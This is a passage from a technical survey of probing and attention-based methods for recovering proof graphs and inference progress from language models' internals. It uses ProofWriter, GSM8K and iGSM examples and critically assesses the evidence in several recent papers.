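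AT2 was tested on summaries and ordinary questions, and deduction would be harder for it. It scores each part of the text separately and adds the scores to predict the effect of removing several parts. If a proof needs both "Erin is cold" and rule 3, removing either one breaks it and removing both does no further damage, so adding the two scores would overstate the effect. AT2 also does not show the order in which the model combined the premises.

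### Premises marked by small weights

A head could also signal that a premise matters by attending to it less. Suppose a head normally spreads its weight evenly over the five statements of the Erin problem, 0.2 each. When a rule's condition holds, the head lowers that rule's weight to 0.02 and raises the other four to 0.245. The rule's vector is then nearly absent from the head's output, and a later layer can detect the absence. Any method that treats large weights as links will rank the most relevant rule last. In their work on graph search, Saparov and colleagues found that small weights could be informative in this way.

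A trained probe is less vulnerable than a fixed rule. The nearest-neighbour classifiers in MechanisticProbe don't assume that large weights mean a premise was used, so they could learn the reverse pattern if it were consistent across problems. But a recent study of individual heads shows that it may not be consistent.

### Query-key scores

Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, looked for heads that separate valid from invalid inferences. They gave a model some premises, a statement to judge and an answer, "true" or "false". For each head they multiplied the query vector of the answer token by the key vector of the token that ends the statement:

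S = q(answer) · k(statement)

A head's QK-score is the quantity it converts into attention weights, which are shares that add up to 1. The head's prediction is the answer with the higher score. Because the score is not a share, an attention sink cannot reduce it. Scoring heads individually also avoids averaging across them.

The experiments used PrOntoQA-OOD problems with one to five inference steps and models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each type of problem, the best head was chosen on 600 questions and tested on several thousand others. Every statement was paired with its negation and the answers were balanced, so checking for the word "not" would not help. The table compares the chosen head with the model's own answer on problems that require only applying rules to facts.

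| Model | Head, depth 1 | Model, depth 1 | Head, depth 5 | Model, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B Chat | 88.9% | 67.7% | 84.4% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.9% | 86.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98.2% | 98.7% | 84.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B Instruct | 99.9% | 100% | 99.4% | 97.6% |

The best head usually did better than the model on deeper problems, although not in Llama-3.1-8B. (Several figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter models are identical in rows that should differ, probably because of a copying error, so they are not in the table.)

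This is good evidence that some heads encode whether a statement follows from the premises, but weaker evidence that the models use those heads. On at least 21% of depth-5 questions, Llama-3-8B's chosen head was right and the model's answer was wrong, so the information was present but didn't determine the answer. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tested the effect of removing heads from Llama-3-8B. At depth 1, removing the ten best heads lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 81.4%. Removing ten random heads lowered it to 84.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the result for the best heads was only about one and a half standard deviations lower. On one-step problems that use a wider set of rules, removing the best heads raised accuracy from 60.2% to 63.8%.

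The direction of a head's score matters because a head can separate valid from invalid statements with the opposite sign. Tulchinskii and colleagues took heads that did well on PrOntoQA-OOD and applied them to PARARULE Plus, a set of English facts and rules similar to ProofWriter. In the DeepSeek model, one head in layer 22 scored between 55% and 74%, depending on the depth, while the model itself scored between 45% and 52%. Another head in the same layer scored between 24% and 34%, so reversing its answers would have made it right 66% to 76% of the time. Such "inverse" heads occurred in the same layers as the ordinary ones in all the models the researchers mapped.

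The QK-score cannot produce a proof tree because it connects the answer to the statement being judged and doesn't involve the individual premises. It also ignores value vectors, as Tulchinskii and colleagues acknowledge, and needs at least about 400 labelled questions to choose a head.

### Where attention has been good evidence

Attention has been most reliable where information from different tokens had not yet mixed, as in Jain and Wallace's word-by-word network and the first layer of Abnar and Zuidema's transformer. GPT-2's search for the k-th smallest number nearly meets this condition because each number is a single token and the numbers are in random order, though information from different numbers can still mix in the upper layers.

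Attention weights have also been more informative when a few inputs decided the answer. Jain and Wallace studied records that indicated diabetes, in which a few words are strong evidence. Shuffling the attention weights on these records changed the predictions considerably, and it was harder to find alternative weights that left the predictions unchanged. Records without diabetes contain no such words, and their weights were easy to replace without changing the predictions.

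The more convincing studies also compare attention weights with the effects of interventions, such as removing part of the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted their coefficients to the effects of such removals. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a court case, tests its attention-based explanations by deleting the sentences with the largest weights and checking whether the prediction changes. Nguyen and colleagues chose their deduction heads by activation patching and only then examined what those heads attended to.

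Hou and colleagues' ProofWriter experiment had few of these advantages. A better test on the Erin problem could use heads chosen by intervention and measure the lengths of their weighted value vectors instead of raw weights. Deleting "Erin is cold" and "Dave is young" one at a time would then show whether only the first deletion changes the answer.

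## Recovering the proof graph from hidden states

Zhong and colleagues look for the proof in the hidden states, which contain the information each token ended up with, rather than in the attention weights, which show where that information came from. They published their method, Reasoning DAG Probing, in January 2026 as *From Chains to DAGs* and revised the paper later that year as *LLMs Think with DAGs*. Their main experiments use ProofWriter and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes.

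The results are fairly good evidence that the hidden states over a statement reflect how far along the proof that statement is. They are weaker evidence that the model represents the proof as a graph, and they don't show whether the model can pick out the premises it needs.

### One run for each statement

The ProofWriter problem about Fiona has 23 premises, made up of nine rules and 14 facts about four people. Its gold proof starts from "Fiona is cold" and derives that she is green, young, smart, red and finally nice. These six statements are the nodes of the graph, and the five rules the proof needs determine only the arrows between them. The recovered graph can therefore show that "Fiona is green" supports "Fiona is young", but not which rule the model used.

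Each statement's vector comes from a separate run, in which the model reads all 23 premises and then that statement, so no single run has to represent the whole graph. The input also leaves out the question, which here is whether Fiona is nice. The vector for "Fiona is smart" can therefore reflect how that statement follows from the facts, but not how it helps answer the question.

### Levels, distances and links

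Let d(v) be the number of steps on the longest path from statement v to the answer. The level of v is

level(v) = max over all statements u of d(u) − d(v)

Zhong and colleagues call this quantity depth. "Fiona is cold" is five steps from the answer, so it has level 0, and "Fiona is nice" has level 5. The distance between two statements is again the length of the longest path between them, so "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is nice" are 4 apart even though they are directly linked.

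A separate linear probe predicts each property. Every probe has one weight per dimension of the hidden state and no added constant, which makes it a rank-1 probe. With z(v) as the vector for statement v, and a different w for each probe, the predictions are

- level score: w · z(v)
- distance: w · |z(u) − z(v)|
- probability of a link: sigmoid(w · |z(u) − z(v)|)

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

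The level probe trains on pairs of statements from the same proof that are one level apart. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the later statement's score minus the earlier one's, so a margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. This rewards the right order without requiring the scores to be close to 0, 1, 2 and so on. The distance probe minimises squared error. The link probe uses the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, with extra weight on linked pairs because they are the minority.

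The level probe is the most restricted of the three, since it sees only one statement's vector at a time.

### Assembling the graph

The rule that turns these predictions into a graph works as follows.

1. Take the statement with the highest level score as the answer.
2. For every pair of statements, draw a candidate arrow from the one with the lower score to the one with the higher score.
3. For each statement except the answer, keep the outgoing arrow with the highest link probability. If two are equal, keep the one with the smaller predicted distance.
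4. Add every other arrow whose link probability is above one threshold and whose predicted distance is below another.

Zhong and colleagues choose both thresholds on problems that they don't use for testing.

Suppose the link probabilities for "Fiona is green" are 0.9 with young, 0.7 with smart, 0.2 with red and 0.6 with nice. Step 3 keeps the arrow to young. If the link threshold is 0.5 and the distance limit is 4, step 4 adds the arrows to smart and nice, which completes the gold links from this statement. A distance limit of 3 would exclude the arrow to nice.

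Some properties of the output come from this rule, not from the model. All arrows run from lower to higher scores, so the graph cannot contain a loop. After step 3, each statement except the answer has exactly one outgoing arrow, so the graph is a tree. Only step 4 can show that the proof uses a conclusion more than once.

The score for a recovered graph is the F1 of its arrows, averaged over problems.

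### Results by layer

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, the probes do poorly in the earliest layers, improve quickly, peak together around layer 25 and get slightly worse towards the end. Zhong and colleagues measure the level and distance probes by Spearman's ρ, another rank correlation, and the link probe by F1. Most of the scores appear only as curves or heat maps.

They also follow one test problem with six gold links through the layers. At layer 0 the statements are jumbled. At layer 8 the recovered graph includes up to four of the gold links, but it has so many links that this means little. By layer 15 three of the intermediate conclusions are in the right order and one more gold link appears. Layer 22 gives the best graph, with five of the six gold links, a nearly perfect order and few false links. At layer 28 the order is the same but the longest gold link is gone, and layers 34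 and 40 add more false links. Recall is also higher than precision over the whole test set, so the typical error is an extra link.

Zhong and colleagues speculate that the decline occurs because the last layers serve purposes less related to reasoning. The information may instead remain but change geometry. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* compares ordinary probes on PrOntoQA with probes that measure distances in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which trees fit with little distortion. In DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, the ordinary probes got substantially worse by the final layer, but the hyperbolic ones did not. In Qwen2.5, a standard instruction-tuned model, the ordinary probes did not decline. Zhong and colleagues found a peak in the middle layers in every model family they tried, so a change specific to reasoning models can't explain all of their results.

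The most suggestive result is that statements at higher levels become readable in later layers. The error is lowest in early layers for level 0 and in late layers for level 5, and the levels between follow in order. One would expect this pattern if the model derived "green", then "young", then "smart" in progressively later layers.

However, a drift in the probe's output could produce the same pattern. Suppose that at one layer the probe predicts 0 for level-0 statements and 4 for level-5 statements, and that at a later layer all its predictions are 0.5 higher. The error at level 5 falls from 1 to 0.5 and the error at level 0 rises from 0 to 0.5, but the probe still orders the statements the same way. Later layers do get worse at low levels as they improve at high ones, and Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a shift of emphasis. Measuring how often the probe correctly orders each pair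 of neighbouring levels at each layer would help distinguish the two explanations, because a constant shift doesn't affect the order.

For links, they find that pairs further apart in level also become readable later. Their plot rescales each group separately, from 0 at its worst layer to 1 at its best. This is reasonable for comparing timing because chance performance differs greatly between groups. But a group whose average precision rose from 0.08 to 0.12 would span the same range as one that rose from 0.90 to 1.00, so the plot can't show whether the probe ever finds the long links reliably.

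### What the baselines rule out

The probes on Qwen3-14B clearly beat three baselines: a run on each statement without the problem, a bag of words, and shuffled labels. The run without the problem has a little signal, which hardly changes across layers.

The first two baselines lack access to the problem, so the lead over them shows that the problem's text matters, but not that the model reasons with it. To show that, Zhong and colleagues would need a baseline that has access to the problem but does no deduction, such as an untrained copy of the model or a classifier that matches words.

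One cue such a baseline could use is that "Fiona is cold" appears word for word in the problem, while the other five statements of the proof don't, because they are derived. A transformer can easily detect that a sentence has occurred before. A probe that did only this would put "Fiona is cold" first and the rest in random order. On a chain of six statements, that would on average give a rank correlation of 0.43 with the true levels and put two thirds of all pairs in the right order. A better test of deduction would measure the correlation over the derived statements alone.

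### How much of the graph is a chain

Few of the test proofs branch much or reuse many conclusions, although the argument for graphs over chains is that real proofs do both. Zhong and colleagues list how many pairs of statements are one to five levels apart and how many of those have a direct link. The last column of this table shows how many pairs there would be if the test set were 1,145 simple chains of six statements each.

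| Levels apart | Pairs | Pairs with a link | Share with a link | Pairs in 1,145 simple chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 5,425 | 0.90 | 5,725 |
| 2 | 4,816 | 518 | 0.11 | 4,580 |
| 3 | 3,575 | 365 | 0.10 | 3,435 |
| 4 | 2,342 | 202 | 0.09 | 2,290 |
| 5 | 1,145 | 88 | 0.08 | 1,145 |

The second and last columns differ by at most about 5%. The typical test proof is therefore one fact followed by five conclusions in a row, with an occasional extra link.

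This is why the rule that links every pair one level apart can reach an F1 of 0.86 from the true levels alone. Even linking every pair in the table, from the lower level to the higher, gives an F1 of 0.54. These figures show how much of the score the levels alone can account for, but they are only roughly comparable with the scores from Zhong and colleagues, who average over problems instead of pooling them.

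Links that span more than one level show where the proof graph differs from a tree. Since d(v) is the length of the longest path from v to the answer, the next statement on that path must be exactly one level up, so every statement except the answer has at least one link that spans a single level. A statement with a longer link must therefore have at least two outgoing links, which means the proof uses it more than once. The 1,173 longer links make up 18% of all links.

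A method that found none of these could still reach an F1 of 0.90. If step 3 picked one correct arrow for each statement and step 4 added nothing, precision would be 1 and recall could be as high as 0.82. So a high F1 alone is not evidence that the model represents the reuse of conclusions.

The three probes also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. In a simple chain, the distance between two statements equals the difference between their levels, and they are linked exactly when this difference is 1. The best reconstructions used moderate to large distance limits. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the long links, but a large limit also excludes few arrows, so the distance probe may add little to the other two. They could check this by assembling the graph without the distance probe.

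A good rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good graph. If the probe swaps the third and fourth statements in a chain of six, the correlation is still 0.94, but linking each statement to the next in the predicted order gets only two of the five links right, because the swap affects the other three. The link probe would have to make up for such errors, which is a good reason to report the recovered graph's score alongside the correlations.

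### Statements the probe never had to find

Zhong and colleagues take their statements from the gold proof, so the probes don't have to identify which statements the proof uses. In the Fiona problem, this removes 13 of the 14 facts, including "Fiona is kind" and everything about Dave, Erin and Gary.

It also removes conclusions that the proof doesn't use. Applying all nine rules until nothing new follows gives 13 derived statements, five about Fiona and eight about other people. For example, Gary is kind and smart, so he is cold, and therefore green. With the 14 facts, that makes 27 true statements, six of which are in the gold graph. Those six form 15 pairs, seven of which have a gold link. All 27 would form 351 pairs, so a randomly chosen pair would have a gold link about 2% of the time instead of 47%.

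The current assembly rule couldn't handle this larger set. Step 3 gives every statement except the answer an outgoing arrow, so any distractor in the input ends up in the recovered proof. The method would need another probe that predicts whether the proof uses a statement. The model would also need to see the question first, since "Gary is cold" is irrelevant only because the question is about Fiona.

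This also limits what the results show about the Erin problem. The probe might place "Erin is cold", "Erin is rough" and "Erin is white" in the right order, but it might equally place "Dave is young" before "Dave is kind". That would show that the model can trace consequences, but not that it can distinguish the ones that matter. Hou and colleagues' usefulness probe, despite its weaknesses, was at least designed to test for that distinction.

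### Larger models, arithmetic and code

Zhong and colleagues also tried other Qwen3 sizes, K2-Think, Phi-4-reasoning, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.2-3B and a reasoning model from Mistral. The middle layers worked best in all of them. The graph was easier to recover from larger models, and Qwen3-0.6B gave the worst results of the Qwen3 models.

This is expected if the probes detect reasoning, because larger models are better at deduction. But larger models also have longer hidden-state vectors, which could also explain the result by giving a linear probe more weights to fit and more features to choose from. This second explanation is a serious one, since widening a random network was enough to make a linear probe succeed in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulations. Running the probes on an untrained copy of the model at each size would separate the two explanations.

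For GSM8K, a language model extracts the gold graph from the worked solution. One problem says that Ernesto is 11 and that in 3 years Jayden will be half Ernesto's age, and asks how old Jayden is now. The graph goes from "Ernesto is 11 years old now" to "In 3 years, Ernesto will be 14 years old". That statement and the one about half his age lead to "In 3 years, Jayden will be 7 years old", which leads to the answer, 4. To match the ProofWriter problems, Zhong and colleagues keep only graphs at least five steps deep, so they exclude this one.

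The probes again peaked in the middle layers. Zhong and colleagues think the probes and the text baselines score higher here than on ProofWriter because real-world statements are easier to tell apart. The wording does help in this example, because a sentence that says how old Jayden is "now" answers the question directly, and a probe could place it last without following the arithmetic.

*H-Probes*, an independent study, reports much weaker results on GSM8K. It uses a model's own written solutions, and another language model judges how the steps depend on each other. The best correlation between predicted and true values was 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for level in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in a chat model of the same size. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which one better describes what models represent.

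*H-Probes* also tested whether a probe trained on small structures works on larger ones, which Zhong and colleagues did not test. In its main task, the model had to find the path between two nodes in a small binary tree. The probes read the hidden states at the nodes the model named in its answer. They were trained on trees with one or two levels below the root and tested on trees with three or four. The distance probe still worked well on problems the model had solved correctly, but the level probe's correlation was only 0.2 to 0.3. *H-Probes* suggests that a distance depends only on two nodes, while a level requires a stable reference to the root. If the same holds for proofs, the graph-assembly rule is fragile, because it uses level scores to choose the answer and to orient every arrow.

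In the graphs for TACO, the programming benchmark, each statement of the reference program depends on the statements that last set the variables it reads and on the loops and conditions around it. A statement with neither kind of dependency is linked to earlier statements, so some of the links reflect only the order of the lines, not reasoning. There are 170 problems for training, 30 for development and 60 for testing.

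### The graph during generation

In another set of experiments, the model also receives the question and writes out its reasoning before answering. Zhong and colleagues stop it after various numbers of tokens and measure how well they can recover the gold graph at each point.

On ProofWriter, Qwen3-14B's correct and incorrect answers start with similar scores. As the model writes, the score rises steadily for answers that turn out to be correct and stays comparatively flat for incorrect ones. The similar starting scores suggest that what the probes recover from the problem alone does not distinguish the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong.

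The scores of the four Qwen3-4B variants vary with how they answer. The base model answers early without much reasoning, and its score hardly changes. The standard and instruction-tuned variants reach correct answers early. The "thinking" variant writes at length, and its score rises well before it gives an answer. The score of Qwen3-0.6B stays low and flat, that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model rises a little, and those of the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models start higher and keep rising. The pattern is similar but noisier on GSM8K and TACO.

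Zhong and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the model's internal organisation is becoming clearer. But the model is also writing out the proof. Once it has written that Fiona is green, therefore young, and therefore smart, the text lists the conclusions in order, and a hidden state can reflect that order without further deduction. A successful solution is more likely to contain the complete list, while a base model that writes almost nothing produces no such list. To test whether the hidden states add anything beyond the text, one could order the statements by their first appearance in it and score the resulting graph for comparison.

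The early rise in the thinking variant is also less surprising than it looks, because this variant reasons before answering and Zhong and colleagues count an answer as correct only once the model has given it. Any measure that grows with the amount of reasoning written so far will rise before accuracy does.

### Steering wrong answers

Finally, Zhong and colleagues used the probes to change Qwen3-4B's behaviour. They paused the model partway through its written reasoning, located the relevant statements in the text and adjusted the hidden states at layer 21. Each adjustment was a single gradient step, limited in size, to reduce the combined loss of the three probes. They then recomputed everything that depended on the changed states and let the model continue, repeating the procedure at later points.

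Without steering, 47 of 363 continuations of initially wrong answers were correct (13%). The model chooses its words partly at random, so a second attempt sometimes succeeds. Steering raised the number to 63, 71 and 73 in three settings (17% to 20%), but at least 290 answers were still wrong in each. Answers that were correct at first barely changed. If the continuations are independent, the three gains are about 1.7, 2.4 and 2.6 standard errors, so the two larger ones are unlikely to be due to chance.

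Zhong and colleagues report no random-direction control, which would push the same hidden states equally far in an arbitrary direction. Without one, the gain could come either from moving towards the proof graph or from disturbing a line of reasoning that had already gone wrong. On true-or-false questions, a disturbance that made the model answer 52 of the wrong cases again at random would correct 26 of them on average, which equals the largest gain. The stability of the correct answers is some evidence against this explanation, since a disturbance strong enough to fix wrong answers should also spoil some right ones. But the model's correct answers may be harder to change than its wrong ones.

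Other results suggest that random changes to a model's hidden states can have large effects. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) examines about 65,000 cases in which patching a hidden state into LLaMA 3.1 8B succeeded on GSM8K. When the researchers replaced the patched state with a random vector of the same length, 20.7% still succeeded. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions rarely worked at a fixed strength, with average accuracies of 23% to 36%. When the method adapted the strength to the context, random directions reached 47% to 72% and were competitive with learned directions on six of 11 tasks, including GSM8K. Zhong and colleagues' steering also adapts to the context, since it computes a new change at every pause.

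A suitable control is not hard to build. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) draws a new random direction for each example, at right angles to the probe's direction and of the same length. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) compares a steering effect with up to 20 random directions and computes

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of random directions and k is how many of them do at least as well as the one under test. If none of 20 random directions produced 73 correct answers, p would be 1/21, or about 0.05. If one did, p would be about 0.10.

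Steering in a random direction would still not test whether the content of the target graph matters. The probe losses need a target graph, and if that target is the gold proof, the steering gives the model information about the solution that it didn't have. In that case, a more informative control would use the same gradient step and size limit but target a wrong graph with the same statements, for instance one with "Fiona is red" and "Fiona is young" swapped. If this fixed as many answers as steering towards the right graph, the improvement would not come from the graph's content.

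## Measuring how many inference steps have been completed

A recovered proof graph shows which statements support which, but not how much of the proof a model has completed at a given moment. To measure this, researchers probe the model repeatedly, after successive layers or successive stretches of written text.

### Layers and written tokens

A model that answers the Erin question immediately can make progress only from layer to layer. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can also make progress as it writes, because it goes through all its layers again for each new token.

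The number of inference steps a model has completed internally may differ from the number it has written down. A model could finish the proof in its layers before writing a word, so that the written steps only spell out a result it already has. Another model could make one inference per sentence and rely on the text to store the results.

A probe can predict which statements the model has already derived, which ones it could derive next, or how many steps remain. Suppose the model has written "Erin is cold, so Erin is rough". It could next derive "Erin is white" or "Dave is kind", but only one step remains because the answer doesn't depend on Dave. When the model writes out its reasoning, the text already contains the derived statements, so a probe can find them there. Predicting the number of steps left is harder because it requires knowing the rest of the proof.

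### Six probes for arithmetic problems

In 2024, Ye and colleagues probed a 12-layer GPT-2-style model they had trained from scratch on iGSM problems with written solutions. The table lists their six probe targets and the counterparts in the Erin problem at the point where the model has written that Erin is rough.

| Target | What the probe predicts | Counterpart in the Erin problem |
|---|---|---|
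| nece(A) | Whether the answer needs A | "Erin is rough": yes. "Dave is kind": no |
| dep(A, B) | Whether A depends on B, directly or through other quantities | "Erin is white" on "Erin is cold": yes |
| known(A) | Whether the solution has already computed A | "Erin is rough": yes. "Erin is white": no |
| value(A) | The value of A, or that it is still unknown | None, since the statements have no numbers |
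| can_next(A) | Whether the next sentence could compute A | "Erin is white": yes. "Dave is kind": yes |
| nece_next(A) | Whether the next sentence could compute A and the answer needs it | "Erin is white": yes. "Dave is kind": no |

To probe for a property of one quantity, Ye and colleagues cut the text off at the point they want to test, append a description of the quantity between two special markers, and run the frozen model on the result. A linear classifier predicts the property from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Because the model was not trained on input in this form, they also train a small adjustment to the input embeddings. They probe for dep before the question appears, for nece right after it, and for the other four properties before each sentence of the solution.

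On problems with 20 operations, five more than in any training problem, accuracy was 98.7% for nece and 99.3% for can_next. On problems with 23 operations, it was 94.7% and 99.0%. For nece_next and dep, the right answer is usually "no", so always answering "no" would be right 92% of the time for nece_next and 83% for dep. But at 20 operations, the nece_next probe recognised 96.5% of the quantities for which the right answer was "yes", and the dep probe was right on 99.0% of the pairs without a dependency and 99.5% of the pairs with one.

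Except on the hardest problems, accuracy for all six targets was high compared with guessing and with the same procedure on an untrained model. The classifier and the adjustment therefore did not learn the tasks on their own.

That comparison does not show how much reasoning each task takes. A counts as computed exactly when the solution contains a sentence defining it, so known and value only require finding that sentence. can_next requires finding what A depends on and checking whether the solution has defined all of it. Any competent language model can do such lookups, though an untrained network can't. Of the six tasks, nece and dep are the most informative about reasoning that the model has not written down.

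### Needed quantities and unasked dependencies

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has identified every quantity the answer needs before it starts to write. The model almost never computes an unneeded quantity, which fits this conclusion. But to write the first sentence, it only has to identify one needed quantity that is ready to compute, so good solutions alone don't imply that it has identified them all.

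The probe is better evidence, but its input appends the quantity's name to the problem, and the model processes that name through all 12 layers. A high score therefore shows that the model can work out whether the answer needs a quantity once the text names it. The model may have worked this out before reading the name, or only afterward. Reading the hidden states at the question's own tokens, with nothing appended, would help distinguish these cases.

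The same weakness affects the more surprising result about dependencies. On pairs in which the answer doesn't need A, the dep probe was still right at least 97% of the time. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a skill that the training data never required, because the solutions leave out quantities the answer doesn't need. However, dep(A, B) has the same answer as nece(B) would have if the question were about A. The model has had to solve that problem for many different questions, and naming A in the probe may work much like asking about A. Even so, the ability carries over to a new form of input, which is notable.

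### Mistakes that the probe predicts

Probes are more convincing when they also explain a model's errors. To produce errors, Ye and colleagues replaced the question in each generated problem with one about another quantity, which changes how much of the problem is relevant. The model then sometimes reached the right answer but computed quantities it didn't need. In their test on problems with 15 operations, it computed 332 such quantities. The nece probe, applied before the model had written anything, had wrongly marked 227 of them (68%) as needed, although it was right on 93.4% of all quantities.

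For wrong solutions, they looked at the first quantity that the model should not have computed at that point. With 20 operations, the nece_next probe gave a false positive for this quantity in 109 of 228 cases (48%), and the can_next probe did in 55 of 227 (24%). Both probes are wrong only about 1% of the time overall, so their errors are strongly associated with the model's errors.

Ye and colleagues say that the errors stem mainly from such internal misjudgments. That claim is too strong for can_next, because in most cases the probe correctly marked the quantity as not ready and the model computed it anyway. The probes would also be of limited use as a warning unless we knew how often a probe marks an unneeded quantity as needed and the model leaves it out.

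### Progress from layer to layer

The results so far come from the final layer, but Ye and colleagues also ran the nece probe after every layer of a 20-layer model. They grouped the needed quantities by their distance from the question, from one step to eight. The probe could identify quantities close to the question from early layers, but more distant ones only from later layers. This is what one would expect from a model that works backward from the question. In the Erin problem, such a model would first identify rule 5 as necessary, then rule 3, and then "Erin is cold".

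A drift in the probe's output could produce the same pattern, as with Zhong and colleagues' levels. Scoring the probe on unneeded quantities as well would rule this out.

A separate experiment supports the idea that the number of layers matters for long chains. On problems with 32 operations, longer than any in training, a model with 4 layers and vectors of 1,920 numbers solved 27.3%. A model about half as large, with 20 layers and vectors of 576 numbers, solved 87.4%. Ye and colleagues caution that one layer may carry out more than one step, so the number of layers doesn't convert directly into a number of steps.

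Vompa and Tammet instead measured forward progress in models with 8 to 128 layers that had learned both to answer directly and to write out the derivation. Their probe tests whether the hidden state at each token of the problem already indicates that the token's attribute is provable.

This probe needs no training on labels. For each layer, Vompa and Tammet compute the rotation that best aligns the hidden states with those of the final layer. They then treat the rotated state h as if it were the model's final state and apply the model's own output step:

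P(provable) = e^a / (e^a + e^b), with a = N(h) · w(provable) and b = N(h) · w(unprovable)

N is the model's final normalisation, and the model uses the two vectors w to choose between the answers "provable" and "unprovable". If rule 5 of the Erin problem got a high P at the token "rough" from layer 3 onwards, the model would represent the intermediate conclusion in the same form as a final answer, although nobody had asked about it.

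On LP problems with proof depths of up to 6, the same range as in training, the probe's F1 rose with the model's number of layers. In models with more layers, the probe could detect whether intermediate conclusions were provable across the whole problem. Vompa and Tammet interpret this as a trace of forward chaining, in which the model marks more and more attributes as proved.

However, the F1 covers all tokens, including the facts, which are provable by definition. These models can recognise facts without deduction because each token comes with a tag that identifies it as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion. Separate scores at each layer for attributes that become provable in round 1, round 2 and so on would show how much of the rise comes from inference and how many inference steps the model has completed by that layer.

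### Layers needed and proofs deeper than the training data

A model that applies one round of rules per layer, like the network Zhang and colleagues built by hand, needs at least as many layers as the proof depth.

The experiments broadly agree. Vompa and Tammet found that learning to write derivations also improved direct answers, but mainly when the model had enough layers. For 4-layer models on LP problems, it added 15.1 percentage points at a proof depth of 2 and only 3.3 points at a depth of 6. (The bound can fail when every rule has a single condition, because a network can then merge rules before applying them.)

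The table gives the accuracy on LP problems with up to 30 attributes. None of the models were trained on proof depths above 6.

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
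| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

On proofs no deeper than those in training, adding layers closes the gap between direct and written answers. On deeper proofs, writing out the steps keeps an advantage at every model size. A shortage of layers cannot fully explain this, because a 16-layer model has enough layers for 12 rounds of deduction but scored 60.3% on the deeper proofs, slightly less than the 8-layer model. It apparently had not learned a step that it could repeat more often. A model that writes out its steps can repeat the same short inference for as long as the proof requires.

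The number of layers is also a poor measure of the number of steps. LP problems took 48 layers, or eight per step, for the accuracy of direct answers to stay within one point of that of written ones at every proof depth up to 6. Vompa and Tammet point out that forward chaining should need far fewer layers, and they do not have a settled explanation. More layers help only with the right training. When trained without the written derivations, the 32-layer model scored 61.6% on LP problems and the 8-layer model scored 65.6%.

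Ordinary pretrained models may have little progress of this kind to measure. Vompa and Tammet also tested open models with about 30 billion parameters, which did no better than guessing at proof depths of 2 or more when they had to answer LP problems directly. Qwen3 was right more than 90% of the time when it could write out its steps.

### Progress through written reasoning

Most recent work on progress in pretrained models therefore looks at the text they write. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, collected solutions to about 25,000 mathematics questions from each of three reasoning models. They divided each solution into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict from one token's hidden state which part it came from. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe reached 30.7% accuracy for DeepScaleR-1.5B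 and 35.9% for Qwen3-4B, and its predictions for Qwen3-4B were off by about one part on average.

These figures dropped to 13.1% and 21.2% on solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, which Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues had kept out of training. A probe that had learned what a nearly finished solution looks like should have done better. As they acknowledge, the drop suggests that the probe relies partly on how many tokens the model has written and how long solutions usually are.

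The probe's target is also uncertain. If a model continues twice from the same 100 tokens, one continuation might take 100 more tokens and the other 300. The same point would then be 50% of the way through one solution and 25% of the way through the other, so a probe can at best predict an average.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) probed for the number of tokens remaining and compared the result with two simple predictors. The first always gives the dataset median. The second, the countdown, estimates the total length from the last token of the prompt and subtracts one for every token written. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the average error was 70.2 tokens with the median, 44.0 with the countdown and 36.6 with a probe that reads every token.

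The countdown is the more useful baseline because it separates a forecast made at the start from information gained later. The probe beat it by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. In the other seven, the hidden states in the middle of the text added little or nothing to the initial estimate.

Remaining length is not the same as remaining inference, though. *DyCon: Dynamic Reasoning Control via Evolving Difficulty Modeling* (2026) used a language model to find where the correct answer first appears in a solution. The median position was 32.7% of the way through the steps for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 42.7% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. A probe trained to predict text position would therefore learn to output about one third at a point where the model may already have derived the answer and gone on to check it.

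*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained probes on early parts of written solutions to predict whether the final answer would be correct. With question difficulty balanced, the probes' predictive signal appeared within the first few tokens and then stayed stable. The paper concludes that models track their own progress, but a measure of progress should change as the solution advances. The result better fits an early estimate of success.

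Latent reasoning offers a target closer to inference steps. The model feeds its own vectors back in as input for several steps instead of writing text. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) converts the vector at each step into word probabilities to track candidate answers to questions based on a graph. Candidates deeper in the graph tended to gain support at later steps, with a rank correlation of 0.833.

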